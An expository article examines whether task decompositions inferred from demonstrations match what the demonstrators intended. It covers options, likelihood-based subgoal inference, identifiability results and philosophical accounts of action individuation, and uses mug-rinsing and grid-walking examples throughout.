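# Do inferred task decompositions reflect what demonstrators intended?

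## Task decompositions and what it would mean to get one right

A task decomposition divides a task into smaller parts, such as subgoals or subtasks, sometimes at several levels. Robots and other learning systems often infer one from a demonstration, which is a recording of someone performing the task, either as a sequence of states and actions or as a video. The subject draws on robotics, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and the psychology of how people perceive activity. The central difficulty is that many decompositions fit the same behavior, so a system can find parts that match the recording well and still miss the parts the demonstrator had in mind.

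Suppose a short recording shows a person reaching for a mug on a kitchen table, carrying it to the sink, rinsing it and setting it on a drying rack. One hand holds the mug the whole way while the other works the tap. Here are three ways to divide the recording.

- Carry the mug to the sink, rinse it, set it on the rack. One part ends when the mug reaches the sink and the next ends when the mug leaves the water.
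- Get the mug clean, then leave it somewhere it will dry. The walk and the rinse now belong together, because the walk happens only for the sake of the rinse.
- Reach with an empty hand, hold the mug, withdraw the empty hand. One part ends when the hand closes and the next when it opens. The rinse has no part of its own.

Merging the walk with the rinse turns the three-step household version into the two-step one, so those two differ only in granularity, or how finely they divide the task. The division by grip differs from both in more than granularity, because it has breaks where they have none, and merging steps can't turn it into either of them or either of them into it.

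Working systems use rules of all these sorts. The method in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) starts a new phase of a demonstration whenever the robot's gripper closes or opens. If a drawer opens during a phase, the system reports that as something the phase achieved and doesn't start a new one. It would presumably treat the kitchen tap the same way. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) also uses grasps and releases, and it cuts a recording in which a white mug goes onto a plate and a chocolate pudding goes beside it into four subtasks. That seems natural, since each object has to be picked up and put down. The same rule gives one long hold for the mug at the sink.

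*Innata-0* (Innata Team, 2026), a robot system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, divides selected recordings by purpose instead. A model that takes in both video and text groups the movements that serve one manipulation goal and starts a new interval when the goal changes. Separate labels record the goal and the motion used to pursue it. *DANLI* (2022), which describes an agent that follows household instructions, is stricter and counts an object state as a subgoal only if the task requires it. In making toast, having picked up the knife and having sliced the bread are subgoals, but having put the knife back on the counter is not, although people often do it.

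### States, boundaries and skills

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the mug is, whether the water is running, and where the hand is. An action is what the agent does at a single time step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every state. A subgoal, such as having the mug under the tap, is a state or condition that someone pursues on the way to a final goal.

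A segmentation divides one recording into consecutive stretches, and a boundary is the moment when one stretch ends and the next begins. A decomposition is more general, since it belongs to the task and could apply to recordings that nobody has made yet. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, define a boundary as the first time step after the person has achieved the current subgoal. If the subgoal was to have the mug under the tap, the boundary comes one step after the mug gets there. Applying this definition requires knowing the subgoals, so someone who has only the video must either guess them first or find the boundaries by some other sign and guess the subgoals from those.

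"Skill" is a looser word. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, observe that researchers have largely used it informally, for any behavior that extends over time. The usual formal counterpart is the option, from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three components:

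- a start set *I*, the states in which the option is available;
- a policy *π*, which picks actions while the option runs;
- a stopping rule *β*, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

At each step of an option, the agent draws an action from *π*, the world moves to a new state *s*, and the option ends with probability *β*(*s*). Once it ends, the agent chooses another. Sutton and colleagues' example is opening a door. The start set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. For the mug, a rinsing option could start whenever the agent holds a dirty mug at the sink and stop once the mug is clean.

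The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions extended in time, and stresses that an option is more than a label. Labeling ten seconds of video "rinse" only names that segment, whereas an option for rinsing would specify what a robot should do with a different mug at a different sink.

The options formalism does not specify how fine or coarse a subtask should be. Sutton and colleagues count a single action as an option that lasts one step, and any two options performed in sequence also form an option. A twitch of the wrist, rinsing a dish, and rinsing it and then putting it in the rack therefore all qualify. Their own example is a journey to a distant city, which involves deciding whether to go, whether to fly or drive, whether to take a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone receiver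 to call one.

An option need not have a subgoal either. Some options stop when a timer runs out, regardless of the state. Klissarov and colleagues use the name "subgoal options" only for options with an objective attached. So when a learning system marks a moment as the end of a skill, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone was trying to reach the state at that moment.

### Why systems infer decompositions

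The most common reason to infer a task decomposition is to reuse its parts. In *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), who use "subtask" for roughly what others call an option or a skill, want to extract parts of past recordings that will help a system with new tasks. Decompositions also simplify planning, because an agent that chooses among whole skills makes a handful of decisions instead of hundreds. Nakahashi and colleagues point out that an assistant who has learned the subgoals of a colleague's task can recognize and support the colleague's actions sooner. Finally, a decomposition can be a clue to what the person wants. If someone took a mug to the sink to clean it, a robot that finds the mug already clean can skip the trip, but if she only wanted it off the table, the robot can leave it by the sink dirty.

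These purposes do not all need the same thing from a decomposition. A robot can reuse a skill even if the demonstrator never thought of it as a unit, but a helper who gets the demonstrator's subgoals wrong will fetch the wrong item. Klissarov and colleagues write of their field that "it is still not clear what constitutes good structure". This is partly because a decomposition can be "good", or "right", with respect to at least four targets.

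### Four targets

**The plan the demonstrator followed** is the sequence of subgoals that governed her movements. *Episodes, events, and models*, a paper on the psychology of events, uses "goal" in a suitably narrow sense, to mean a mental state that governs an immediate, ongoing sequence of actions. This excludes career goals but includes the goal of meeting a friend across town. The walk there remains one event until the walker arrives, even though the surroundings change all the way.

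The plan someone follows can differ from the plan she began with. For example, she might head for the dishwasher, find it full and use the sink instead. *HEIR* (2026), which concerns people's requests to robots, has annotators record both a nominal plan that one could infer before the robot moves and the subtask sequence the robot then carries out. The two may differ because, for instance, something was out of reach. Neither record gives direct access to anyone's mind, but keeping them separate avoids the common mistake of confusing what someone meant to do with what happened.

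**The plan they would report** is the one demonstrators describe when asked, during the task or afterwards. It is the closest anyone can get to the followed plan by asking, but it depends on what they noticed, what they remember and how much detail they think the questioner wants. They may leave out much of a practiced routine.

Psychologists study how observers divide activity with a task called event segmentation, in which people watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception* had participants segment a football match and told them twice that there was no right or wrong way to do it. *The metacontrol of event segmentation* compared viewers told to make the units as small as possible with viewers given no instruction about size, so in that experiment granularity was partly the experimenter's choice.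 Granularity can also depend on what the viewer is attending to. In an example from *Organisation of event files*, making tea can be one event or several (opening a cupboard, taking out a cup, adding a tea bag, filling the kettle).

Kurby and Zacks, two psychologists who study how people follow everyday activities, start from the idea that human activity is organized into goals and subgoals, and that viewers may divide it according to the goals they perceive. If so, the boundaries viewers mark with button presses carry some information about the actor's plan. But viewers have to infer the actor's goals, much as the robot does.

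A task decomposition can be judged by how useful its parts are for what the learner has to do. *VOLT* (2026) divides a human demonstration into stretches that a robot can safely speed up and stretches that it should perform at the demonstrated pace. For the mug, the robot might speed up the empty-handed reach and keep to the demonstrated pace at the rack. This division suits a robot that has to work fast, even if no demonstrator had it in mind. The learner can also be a person. *IBES*, which presents a tool for creating instructions, had people divide the same recordings under two tasks, marking events in one and the steps of an instruction in the other.

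Qiu and colleagues would object to separating the learner's division of a task so far from the demonstrator's. They argue that the rule for segmenting recordings should agree with the process that generated them, in which subgoals select the actions, and that a rule that conflicts with this process may harm both the segmentation and the imitation that depends on it. This may well be true for many tasks, but a claim about how the two divisions relate needs evidence, since a robot with a different body or a different job could do better with its own division.

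### How the targets come apart

Suppose the person in the kitchen is talking on the phone while she clears the table before guests arrive. Her movements serve two subgoals, getting the mug off the table and leaving it somewhere out of the way. She also rinses the mug, but only from habit. When a researcher asks her about it ten minutes later, she answers, "I washed the mug and put it on the rack." Her answer is honest, but it includes the rinse as a step and leaves out getting the mug off the table.

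Viewers of the video know nothing about the guests. They might well press the button when the water starts and again when it stops, because those are the most conspicuous changes on the screen. An engineer who wants to train a one-armed robot on the same video cares about a step nobody has mentioned: the mug has to be turned upside down before it goes on the rack. Turning a wet object over without dropping it is a skill worth isolating, since the robot can use it again on glasses and bowls.

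Each of these four divisions is correct for its own target, but scoring one against another is misleading. The engineer's extra boundary counts as an error when measured against the viewers' button presses. A system that reproduced the presses exactly would get a perfect score without identifying the goal, which was to clear the table.

The targets will often agree. Someone who works through a printed recipe line by line probably follows the printed steps, reports them if asked, and appears to an onlooker to be following them. How far this agreement extends to other tasks is an empirical question, and evidence about one target counts toward another only where there is reason to think the two agree for that kind of task.

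Researchers offer six main kinds of evidence that an inferred division is right. The most direct comes from experiments where the answer is set in advance. In Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse scenario, for example, each worker has a list of items to deliver, and those items are the subgoals. The table matches each kind of evidence to the target it bears on most directly.

| Evidence | What the researcher checks the division against | Target |
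|---|---|---|
| Experiments with known plans | Subgoals assigned in advance | The plan followed, if the demonstrator kept to the assignment |
| Motion statistics | Shifts in speed, contact or other signals | None directly; the plan followed, if movement shifts where subgoals change |
| Human-marked boundaries | Moments that viewers mark in a recording | The division observers see |
| Human ratings | People's judgments of a finished division | The division observers see, or at least accept |
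| Success on new tasks | How well a learner performs with the resulting skills | The division most useful to that learner |
| Descriptions in words | Narration by the demonstrator, or labels by someone else | The plan reported, if the demonstrator is speaking; otherwise the division observers see |

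## Why one behavior fits many subgoal sequences

The recording of the mug could reasonably be divided in three ways, and watching it again would not rule any of them out. Researchers usually compare candidates like these by their likelihood, the probability each one gives to the observed behavior. Most systems that infer skills or subgoals rely on likelihood somewhere, but likelihood alone is a poor way to judge decompositions.

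### The likelihood of a subgoal sequence

Nakahashi and colleagues set out the calculation in a form that is easy to follow. The explanation is a list of subgoals that the demonstrator pursues in order, ending with her destination. Since a boundary follows each subgoal she reaches, the list fixes all the boundaries. The likelihood is a product over the segments, and within each segment a product over the time steps:

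P(*s* | *g*) = ∏ₘ ∏ₜ P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *g*ₘ)

*s* is the recorded sequence of states, *g* is the list of subgoals, *m* runs over the segments and *t* over the steps in segment *m*. If the recorded states miss a subgoal or reach the subgoals in the wrong order, the likelihood is zero. Each factor depends only on the current subgoal, so under this model someone carrying a mug to the sink moves without regard to the drying rack.

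Computing the factors requires a model of how a person heads for a subgoal. Nakahashi and colleagues assume that she plans approximately rationally. Her probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(*β* *Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the value of taking that action and then continuing toward the current subgoal. At *β* = 0 she acts at random, and when *β* is large she almost always takes the best action. In their warehouse, each step loses 2 points, arriving with everything done earns 100, and *β* is 6.

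A recording of *T* steps can be segmented in 2^(*T*−1) ways, because each of the *T* − 1 joints between steps either is a boundary or isn't. Six steps have 32 possible segmentations, and ten seconds of robot data at ten steps per second have 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. If each segment also carries one of *K* skill labels, the count rises to *K*(*K* + 1)^(*T*−1), which is 486 for six steps and two skills.

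### A grid example

Suppose someone walks across a floor of square tiles from (0,0) to (4,2), one tile at a time. A shortest route takes six steps, four to the right and two up. She goes right, right, up, right, right, up, passing through (2,1) because she wants to pick up a key there. An observer can see her route but can't see the key.

For simplicity, suppose that she always takes a shortest path to her current subgoal and that all shortest paths are equally likely. Without any subgoal there are 15 shortest paths, so hers has probability 1/15. With a subgoal at (2,1), there are three shortest paths to the subgoal and three from there to the goal, so hers has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The table gives the same calculation for other lists of subgoals.

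| Assumed subgoals before the destination | Shortest paths that fit | Likelihood of her route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1/15 |
| (2,1), the true one | 9 | 1/9 |
| (2,0) | 6 | 1/6 |
| (4,1) | 5 | 1/5 |
| (2,0) and (4,1) | 3 | 1/3 |
| (2,0), (2,1) and (4,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Every tile on her route | 1 | 1 |

Adding a subgoal on her route can rule out other paths she might have taken but never the one she took, so the likelihood can rise or stay level but cannot fall. Four of the 32 possible lists reach the maximum likelihood of 1, including the list that makes every tile a subgoal. That list is useless as an account of her plan because it treats every tile she visited as a place she wanted to reach, yet it is among the lists that maximum likelihood selects.

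The true subgoal does badly even against other single subgoals. Both (2,0) and (4,1) beat it simply because they lie on the edge of the grid, where few shortest paths go.

More recordings help, but slowly. Suppose the observer sees five trips from (0,0) to (4,2), all passing through (2,1). The likelihood is (1/9)^5 with that subgoal and (1/15)^5 without it, so the evidence favors the subgoal by (15/9)^5, or about 13 to 1. Someone with no subgoal would pass through (2,1) on all five trips about 8% of the time. Suppose also that the observer began by giving even odds to "no subgoal" and "one subgoal somewhere", with the second half split equally among the 13 tiles other than the start and the destination. After five trips, the observer would consider (2,1) about as probable as no subgoal.

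If each trip can have its own list of subgoals, the useless answer of listing every tile on the trip again has the highest likelihood. Five such lists, one per trip, have a combined likelihood of 1, which is 59,049 times the likelihood under the true subgoal. Requiring all five trips to share one list rules this out unless she took exactly the same route each time.

The figure of 13 to 1 also depends on the assumed planner. Nakahashi and colleagues' planner chooses one step at a time, so a reliable walker is equally likely to take either of two equally good steps. Under that model, a trip through (2,1) favors the subgoal by 2 to 1 if she starts to the right, and by 4 to 1 if she goes up and then right twice. (After going up, a person bound for (2,1) has no choices left before reaching it, while a person bound for (4,2) still has two.) Five such trips favor the subgoal by between 32 to 1 and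 1,024 to 1, depending on the routes. The recordings are the same under both planners, and neither planner is obviously the better description of a person crossing a room.

### One skill per step, one skill per trajectory

In the grid example, the planner was fixed and only the subgoals had to be inferred. Systems that learn skills usually fit the skills' policies too, which allows a second useless answer at the other extreme. A single skill can store the whole trip: go right at (0,0), go right at (1,0), go up at (2,0), and so on. This skill reproduces the recording with probability 1 but has no internal boundaries.

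In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe two extreme ways to divide trajectories into skills. One assigns a separate skill to each entire trajectory. The other learns skills that last a single time step, which reproduces the original actions. Either can reconstruct the data perfectly, but neither is much help with a new task. They therefore call the maximum likelihood objective "underspecified", and they ran into the problem even on simple tasks. To address it, they add a preference for skills that compress the data, which the likelihood does not contain.

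The same thing happens in practice with systems that stop short of the extremes. *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018) examines the options that the Deep Discovery of Options method infers from an expert's unlabeled trajectories. Some of the options had too high a probability of stopping, which pushes toward one skill per step. The options could also collapse into a single mode. Adding a term to the objective that drives the options' policies apart prevented the collapse without reducing performance, so performance was no basis for choosing between the collapsed options and the distinct ones.

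Many newer methods treat the sequence of skills as a hidden variable. Klissarov and colleagues explain that such a method sums the probability of the recording over every possible skill sequence, so maximizing the sum fits the model to the data without fixing particular skills in advance. The model also includes a prior, a probability distribution over skill sequences before the recording is taken into account. When several sequences explain a recording equally well, their ranking depends on the prior, which comes from the designer's choices or from other recordings.

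### Other ways to fit the same recording

A model that labels rinsing "skill 1" and carrying "skill 2" fits exactly as well as one with the numbers swapped. With five skills, there are 120 equivalent numberings. The choice of numbering doesn't affect the boundaries between skills, but anyone comparing two models, or a model and a person, must first match up the labels.

Subgoals at several levels can be real at once, so a system that reports one level isn't wrong about the others, but it hasn't found the only correct decomposition. Qiu and colleagues discourage splits that are finer than desired by penalizing the number of active subtasks, on the intuition that subtasks should be sparse. They add another penalty for cases where two subtasks contain similar stretches and either could account for the same data.

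If a subgoal lies on a shortest path to the destination, pursuing it may look the same as ignoring it. Nakahashi and colleagues included warehouse jobs in which a worker could collect every item on the list without leaving the shortest path, and they describe such paths as giving no direct evidence for any subgoal. Workers are also encouraged to pick up "add-on" items that are not on the list when this takes no extra steps, so an item they collect may never have been assigned. One of the simpler models that they compare with their own always chooses the highest-likelihood list for a path, so it infers that every item along the way was on the list.

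**Odd subgoals and imperfect planners.** Suppose that the walker on the grid goes up to (2,2) and then on to (2,3), one row past her destination, before turning back. Perhaps she wanted something at (2,3), or perhaps she wasn't paying attention. The relative likelihood of these two explanations depends on *β*. With Nakahashi and colleagues' step cost, a step in the wrong direction loses her 4 points, because she has to undo it later. If she has no subgoal at (2,3), then at their *β* of 6 the step up to it is about 4 × 10^−11 times as probable as the correct step, so taking it is overwhelming evidence of a subgoal. At *β* = 0.5 it is about one seventh as probable, so taking it is only weak evidence.

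An observer can also try to estimate *β* from the recording, but this estimate and the inferred subgoals affect each other. Each time a new subgoal accounts for a strange step, the planner looks more reliable, which makes the next strange step look more like evidence of another subgoal.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a third possibility, that people often use a routine that suits a problem without being optimal for it because working out the best plan is too much effort. Someone might always walk around the table clockwise, even when the other way is shorter. An observer who assumes step-by-step planning would conclude that the person is careless or has an unexplained subgoal on the far side of the table. The model therefore assumes that people choose imperfectly among whole routines, called options, as well as among single actions. The observer still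 sees only the states and actions and cannot see which options the person chose.

### What the theorems recover

Collecting more recordings reduces some of these ambiguities but not others. An explanation is non-identifiable if no amount of the available kind of data can distinguish it from its rivals. Several mathematical results give conditions under which hidden skills, subgoals or actions are identifiable, but these conditions often assume part of what an observer of a demonstration wants to find out.

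#### Expectation-maximization

*Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) analyzes a method that learns options from an unsegmented sequence of states and actions. The method uses expectation-maximization (EM), which starts with a guess at the parameters of the option policies, the stopping rules and the rule for choosing options. It uses this guess to compute, for every moment, the probability that each option was running and that the previous one had just stopped. It then refits the parameters to those probabilities and repeats both steps.

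Their theorem bounds the distance between the estimate and the true parameters. After *n* rounds, with high probability, the distance is at most

*κ*ⁿ × (initial distance) + *Δ* / (1 − *κ*)

where *κ* is a contraction factor smaller than 1 and *Δ* shrinks as the recording gets longer. With enough data, the method comes as close as anyone likes to the true option policies.

The conditions are demanding, though. The expert must be using options of the assumed type, which Zhang and Paschalidis modify slightly from the usual one so that an option sometimes gives way to a random one before it has stopped. The learner must know the form of the expert's policy and the number of options. It must also start close to the true parameters, and its starting point determines which of the equivalent labelings it ends up with. An assumption called identifiability requires each round near the true parameters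 to have one clearly best update. Finally, *κ* must be below 1, which Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge is hard to verify for a practical policy.

They illustrate the theorem with four states in a row and an expert who has two options, heading for the left end and heading for the right end. The true values of the three parameters are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and EM starts from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. On 50 recordings of up to 10,000 steps each, the average error fell exponentially at first and was lower for longer recordings. After about 300 rounds it rose slightly and leveled off, because EM had converged to a bad solution on some recordings. Even in this small example, they could not verify that *κ* is below 1.

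This is reassuring if we already know that a demonstrator works by options and roughly what the options are, but it gives no way to check whether she does. If the person with the mug follows some other kind of plan, EM still returns a set of options, but we can no longer use the theorem to relate them to her plan.

#### Subgoals as selection variables

Qiu and colleagues instead ask what kind of variable a subgoal is. They consider three ways a hidden variable could connect a state and an action. A confounder influences both, as the weather might. An intermediate variable is affected by the state and affects the action. A selection variable is affected by both, and the data contain only the cases in which it takes a certain value. They argue that subgoals are selection variables, since actions bring a subgoal about, and a demonstration shows the actions that served the chosen subgoal.

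State and action are independent given a confounder or an intermediate variable, but they remain dependent given a selection variable. For example, if we know that the mug ended up at the sink, learning that the hand started to the left of the sink tells us that it moved right. Their first proposition shows that this dependence is sufficient to identify the hidden variable as a selection. Adding the condition that the current subgoal and the next action remain dependent given the next subgoal makes the test necessary as well as sufficient. They also derive that the next state should not depend on the subgoal once the state and action are known, because the physics of the kitchen is the same whatever the person wants.

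The propositions assume that the dependencies in the data exactly match those in the causal graph, and that the hidden variable has the same role throughout. The basic version also assumes that this variable has only one of the three roles at a time. Qiu and colleagues relax that last assumption and show that the sufficient condition still holds when there are also higher-level subgoals.

They ran the tests on synthetic sequences of colors and on 100 simulated driving trajectories, half along one path and half along another. In the driving data, the first two tests rejected independence (*p*-values of about 0 and 10^−7) and the third did not (*p* = 0.40). The *p*-values for the color data were 0, 0 and 0.99. These results agree with the theory, although a high *p*-value only means that the test found no dependence.

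These results do not prove that subgoals are selections. Ordinarily, we think of a person as looking at the state, having a subgoal in mind, and choosing an action because of both. This model is not among the three, since it has a direct link from state to action, but it predicts the same outcome for all three tests. The color data show how this can happen. Qiu and colleagues generate each action as the difference between the state and the subgoal, so the subgoal is an input to the action.

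Even if subgoals are selections, the tests only check whether a candidate variable behaves like a subgoal. They don't identify which set of subgoals is the demonstrator's. To choose a set, Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that can generate all the recorded segments, with different options wherever the data show different policies in the same state. If some people turn left at a crossroads and others turn right, two options are needed. Intentions that always lead to the same actions share one option, so wanting the mug clean and wanting it off the table would count as the same subtask for the whole walk to the sink.

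In the driving example, their method cuts each trajectory into three parts, at the two points where the paths cross. But each simulated driver's task was to follow one path from end to end. The boundaries mark where the two groups of trajectories conflict, which is useful for a learner that has to imitate both, but there is no sign that any driver finished one thing and started another there. For best performance, the researchers also assumed the number of subtasks was known and supplied it, though they expect an upper bound would be enough.

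Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, extend this line of work to recordings in which tasks overlap, stop and resume. They cut a recording into segments of equal length, as short as two steps, and test whether two segments share a given task. The test takes one state from each segment and checks whether the two depend on each other when the task and the states immediately before and after each one are held fixed. Holding the neighboring states fixed blocks influence that passes from one step to the next. Under the theorem's assumptions, any remaining dependence means that both segments serve the task. Repeating the test for every pair of segments recovers when each task is active.

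This is a stronger result than Qiu and colleagues' because it does not assume that one subtask finishes before the next begins. In simulations with up to 20 time steps and up to 10 tasks, the method recovered the timetable more accurately than Qiu and colleagues' method, though accuracy fell as the problems grew. The simulations used 10,000 samples each, far more than anyone is likely to have from one person doing a household task.

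However, the theorem requires that the tasks be observed, inferred separately, or drawn from a large pool of candidates, and that each appear in at least two segments. In the test on sports videos, the tasks were labels for the behavior of the people on screen. The method cannot discover a task such as "clear the table before the guests arrive" if it is not in the pool.

#### Diverse demonstrators

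*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers recordings that show what happened but not which actions people took. Its example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. Nobody can tell from the video alone whether a viewer is using a remote control or the set is broken. But if the channel changes at different rates for different viewers, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, the difference must come from their actions.

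Schur proves that data from one demonstrator is generally not enough to identify the effects of the hidden actions. Each person's probability distribution over the next observation is a mixture of those effects, weighted by how likely that person is to choose each action. If there are at least as many demonstrators as actions and their tendencies differ enough, the true effects are the least spread-out set that explains everyone's data. This recovers the effects exactly, except for the names of the actions, which a few labeled examples can supply. The theorem assumes that the number of actions is known, that each recording is labeled with its demonstrator, and that the world responds in the same way to everyone.

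Hidden actions are not subgoals. An action lasts one step and shows itself in the next observation, while a subgoal lasts for many steps and shows itself in the choice of actions. The algebra does have a close analogue:

P(action | state, person) = Σ over subgoals of P(action | state, subgoal) × P(subgoal | state, person)

Schur's argument assumes that everyone pursuing a given subgoal acts in the same way, which is false if, for example, one of them is left-handed. It also needs at least as many available actions as subgoals in each state. The grid has four possible moves, so the argument could separate at most four subgoals at any tile, and it could not separate subgoals that call for the same move, as (2,0) and (4,0) do from the start. Using longer sequences of actions could separate more subgoals, but only if the subgoal stays the same throughout each sequence, and finding where subgoals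 change was the original problem. The general idea that differences between people are informative still applies here, but Schur's guarantee does not.

#### Results about other structure

Two further results leave the question open for skills. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that practices sufficiently diverse skills can recover the true features of its environment, such as positions, up to a linear transformation. The skills are vectors that the training procedure draws at random, so there is no demonstrator whose skills the method could recover. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) shows that the structure of prerequisites among subgoals is identifiable only up to what it calls discoverable parents, so an algorithm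 cannot in general find every prerequisite. Knowing the prerequisites rules out some plans but usually leaves several that could work.

### Data that narrow the choice

Detours are the strongest ordinary evidence for a subgoal because they take extra effort. In one of Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse jobs, every path leaves the shortest route to collect item 5, and their model infers that item 5 is the only item on the list. As with the step to (2,3), how strongly a detour supports a subgoal depends on how reliably the demonstrator plans, so it helps to have other recordings of her heading straight for a known destination.

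An experimenter can produce detours by changing where people start. If the walker who wants the key at (2,1) starts from (0,2) instead of (0,0), the direct route to (4,2) takes four steps along the top row, while the route through the key takes six. An observer would learn more from one such detour than from the five trips from the original corner, because a perfect planner with no subgoal would never make it. If she instead walks straight along the top row, she at least did not insist on getting the key.

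Recordings from one starting point give little information about the places they do not visit. *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Alt, Šošić and Koeppl, 2019) demonstrates this with a model that attaches a subgoal to every state of a small grid with walls. When the model treats the subgoals of different states as independent, the demonstrations give no information about goals in the states they missed. Averaging over all possible subgoals there tends to send the agent toward the center of the grid. A prior that makes nearby states likely to share a subgoal gives a visibly better reconstruction of the expert's behavior. Away from the recorded states, that improvement comes from the assumption that goals vary smoothly, which may not hold for a given person.

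Recordings of several trips or several people help when at least some of them share a subgoal list. Nakahashi and colleagues' model lets recordings share lists and lets the number of lists grow, but it gives new lists a low prior probability. At their settings, the prior probability that the eighth path needs its own list is about 1 in 470. Repeated coincidences across paths therefore become evidence for a shared list. In one job with two lists, item 1 alone and item 3 alone, every path was an efficient route to the destination, yet the model recovered both lists by weighing how often such pickups would happen by chance. This approach assumes how often people share plans. If each worker had a private plan, it would tend to merge those plans.

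Some subgoals stay hidden even when the starting point varies. A worker who wants the add-on item only when getting it takes no extra steps will never make a detour for it. To an observer, she looks like someone who happens to pass the shelf, so asking her may be the surest way to find out whether she meant to take the item.

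## Whether an action has one correct description

The warehouse worker either meant to take the add-on item or didn't, and a researcher who asks her can expect an answer, even though the recording doesn't show it. The woman with the mug is a harder case. She carried the mug to the sink and rinsed it, and in doing so she also got it clean. If a researcher asks which of these she was "really" doing, there may be no correct answer.

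A demonstrator's decomposition is unknowable if she has one that the available evidence cannot reveal, and indeterminate if no single decomposition exists. The ambiguities in the previous section are mostly of the unknowable kind, and a recording from a new starting point, or a question to the walker, can resolve some of them. If the decomposition is indeterminate, no further evidence will help, and a score of 80% against "the true subgoals" means only that the system matched 80% of the subgoals somebody chose.

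### The man at the pump

The best-known example in this debate comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until they can no longer be cured. The man is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe concludes that these are four descriptions of one action.

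Asking "why?" reveals the order of the descriptions. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, the man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he pumps because he is replenishing the house's supply. Each answer is another description of what he is already doing. Likewise, the woman is holding the mug under the tap because she is rinsing it, and she is rinsing it because she is getting it clean.

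Rinsing the mug and getting it clean happen at the same time, whereas the subgoals in a list follow one another. The three-step and two-step divisions of the mug recording can therefore both be correct, because they describe different levels of the same activity.

An action can have many true descriptions but be intentional under only some of them. With one blow, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. The woman at the sink may be wetting her sleeve and blocking the light from the window. If someone asks why she is wetting her sleeve, she can reject the question by saying that she hadn't noticed. Such descriptions are true, but they don't belong in the series. A system that reported "wet the sleeve" as one of her steps would be wrong about her plan, however well the step fitted the video.

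Anscombe also gives a test for whether two levels belong together. Someone who does P in order that Q must treat "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with that intention. Suppose a housemate says the water is off, so taking the mug to the sink won't get it clean. If the woman was going to clean it, she has to change her plan or explain why the housemate is mistaken. If she only wanted the mug off the table, she can carry on.

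The division by grip is a more awkward case because the woman holds the mug on purpose, but a single long "hold" combines periods for which she would give different reasons. She holds it first to carry it to the sink, then to rinse it, and then to get it to the rack.

The pump example also shows how the unknowable differs from the indeterminate. Suppose two men make exactly the same movements, but only one knows about the poison and wants the people in the house dead. Only he is poisoning them intentionally. There is a fact about which man is which, but a film of their arms can't show it. But the question of whether either man is pumping or replenishing the supply has no single correct answer, because he is doing both.

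### Where an action ends

People can also extend the description of an action to include its effects. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. In his example, Jones turns a key, opens a door, startles Smith and thereby kills him, all with one set of bodily movements. People talk this way only about agents. If Jones hits a ball through a window with a bat, people would say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did.

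In "Agency", a 1971 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson accepts the accordion effect but objects to Feinberg's account of it. Feinberg wrote of puffing out an action to include an effect. Davidson argues that an action extended in this way would last longer, so it couldn't be the same event, and that only the description expands to include the effect. When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, the killing is the movement of her hand, described by its result. It takes no longer than the movement, because she has nothing left to do while the poison works.

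This matters for any system that places a boundary at the moment someone achieves a subgoal, as Nakahashi and colleagues' model does. If the woman's subgoal is to have a dry mug, the boundary falls perhaps an hour after she has left the kitchen. On Davidson's account, her part was over when she let go of the mug. Anscombe had already raised the difficulty by asking when the man at the pump does the poisoning. Davidson later dropped his first answer to a similar question, whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. Two systems with different conventions could infer the same plan and still place a boundary at different times.

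Davidson's essay also suggests a limit on how fine a plan can be. He argues that all our actions are, strictly, movements of the body, but adds that an agent must know what she is doing under some description. Someone tying her shoelaces may be able to describe her finger movements only as whatever it takes to tie them. A system could divide the tying into twelve real finger movements, but they wouldn't be twelve things she meant to do.

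Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) rejects Davidson's view that flipping a switch and turning on a light can be one action under two descriptions. Goldman counts them as two actions because they differ in their properties, and by Leibniz's law identical things share every property. Suppose that a man's piano playing puts one child to sleep and wakes another. It sounds wrong to say that his putting the first child to sleep woke the second. A defender of Davidson has to reply that this is true but misleading.

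Goldman's view needs an account of how the actions are related. The relation can't be ordinary causation because, as the University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* points out, flipping the switch doesn't cause one's turning on the light. Goldman calls it level-generation, meaning that in the right circumstances, such as when the bulb works, doing one thing amounts to doing the other. According to *Ways and Means* (1972), which criticizes this approach, Goldman also uses the idea to define a basic action as one whose performance doesn't depend on knowing about such relations. Moving a finger would qualify, but turning on a light by the switch would not, because it requires knowing what the switch does.

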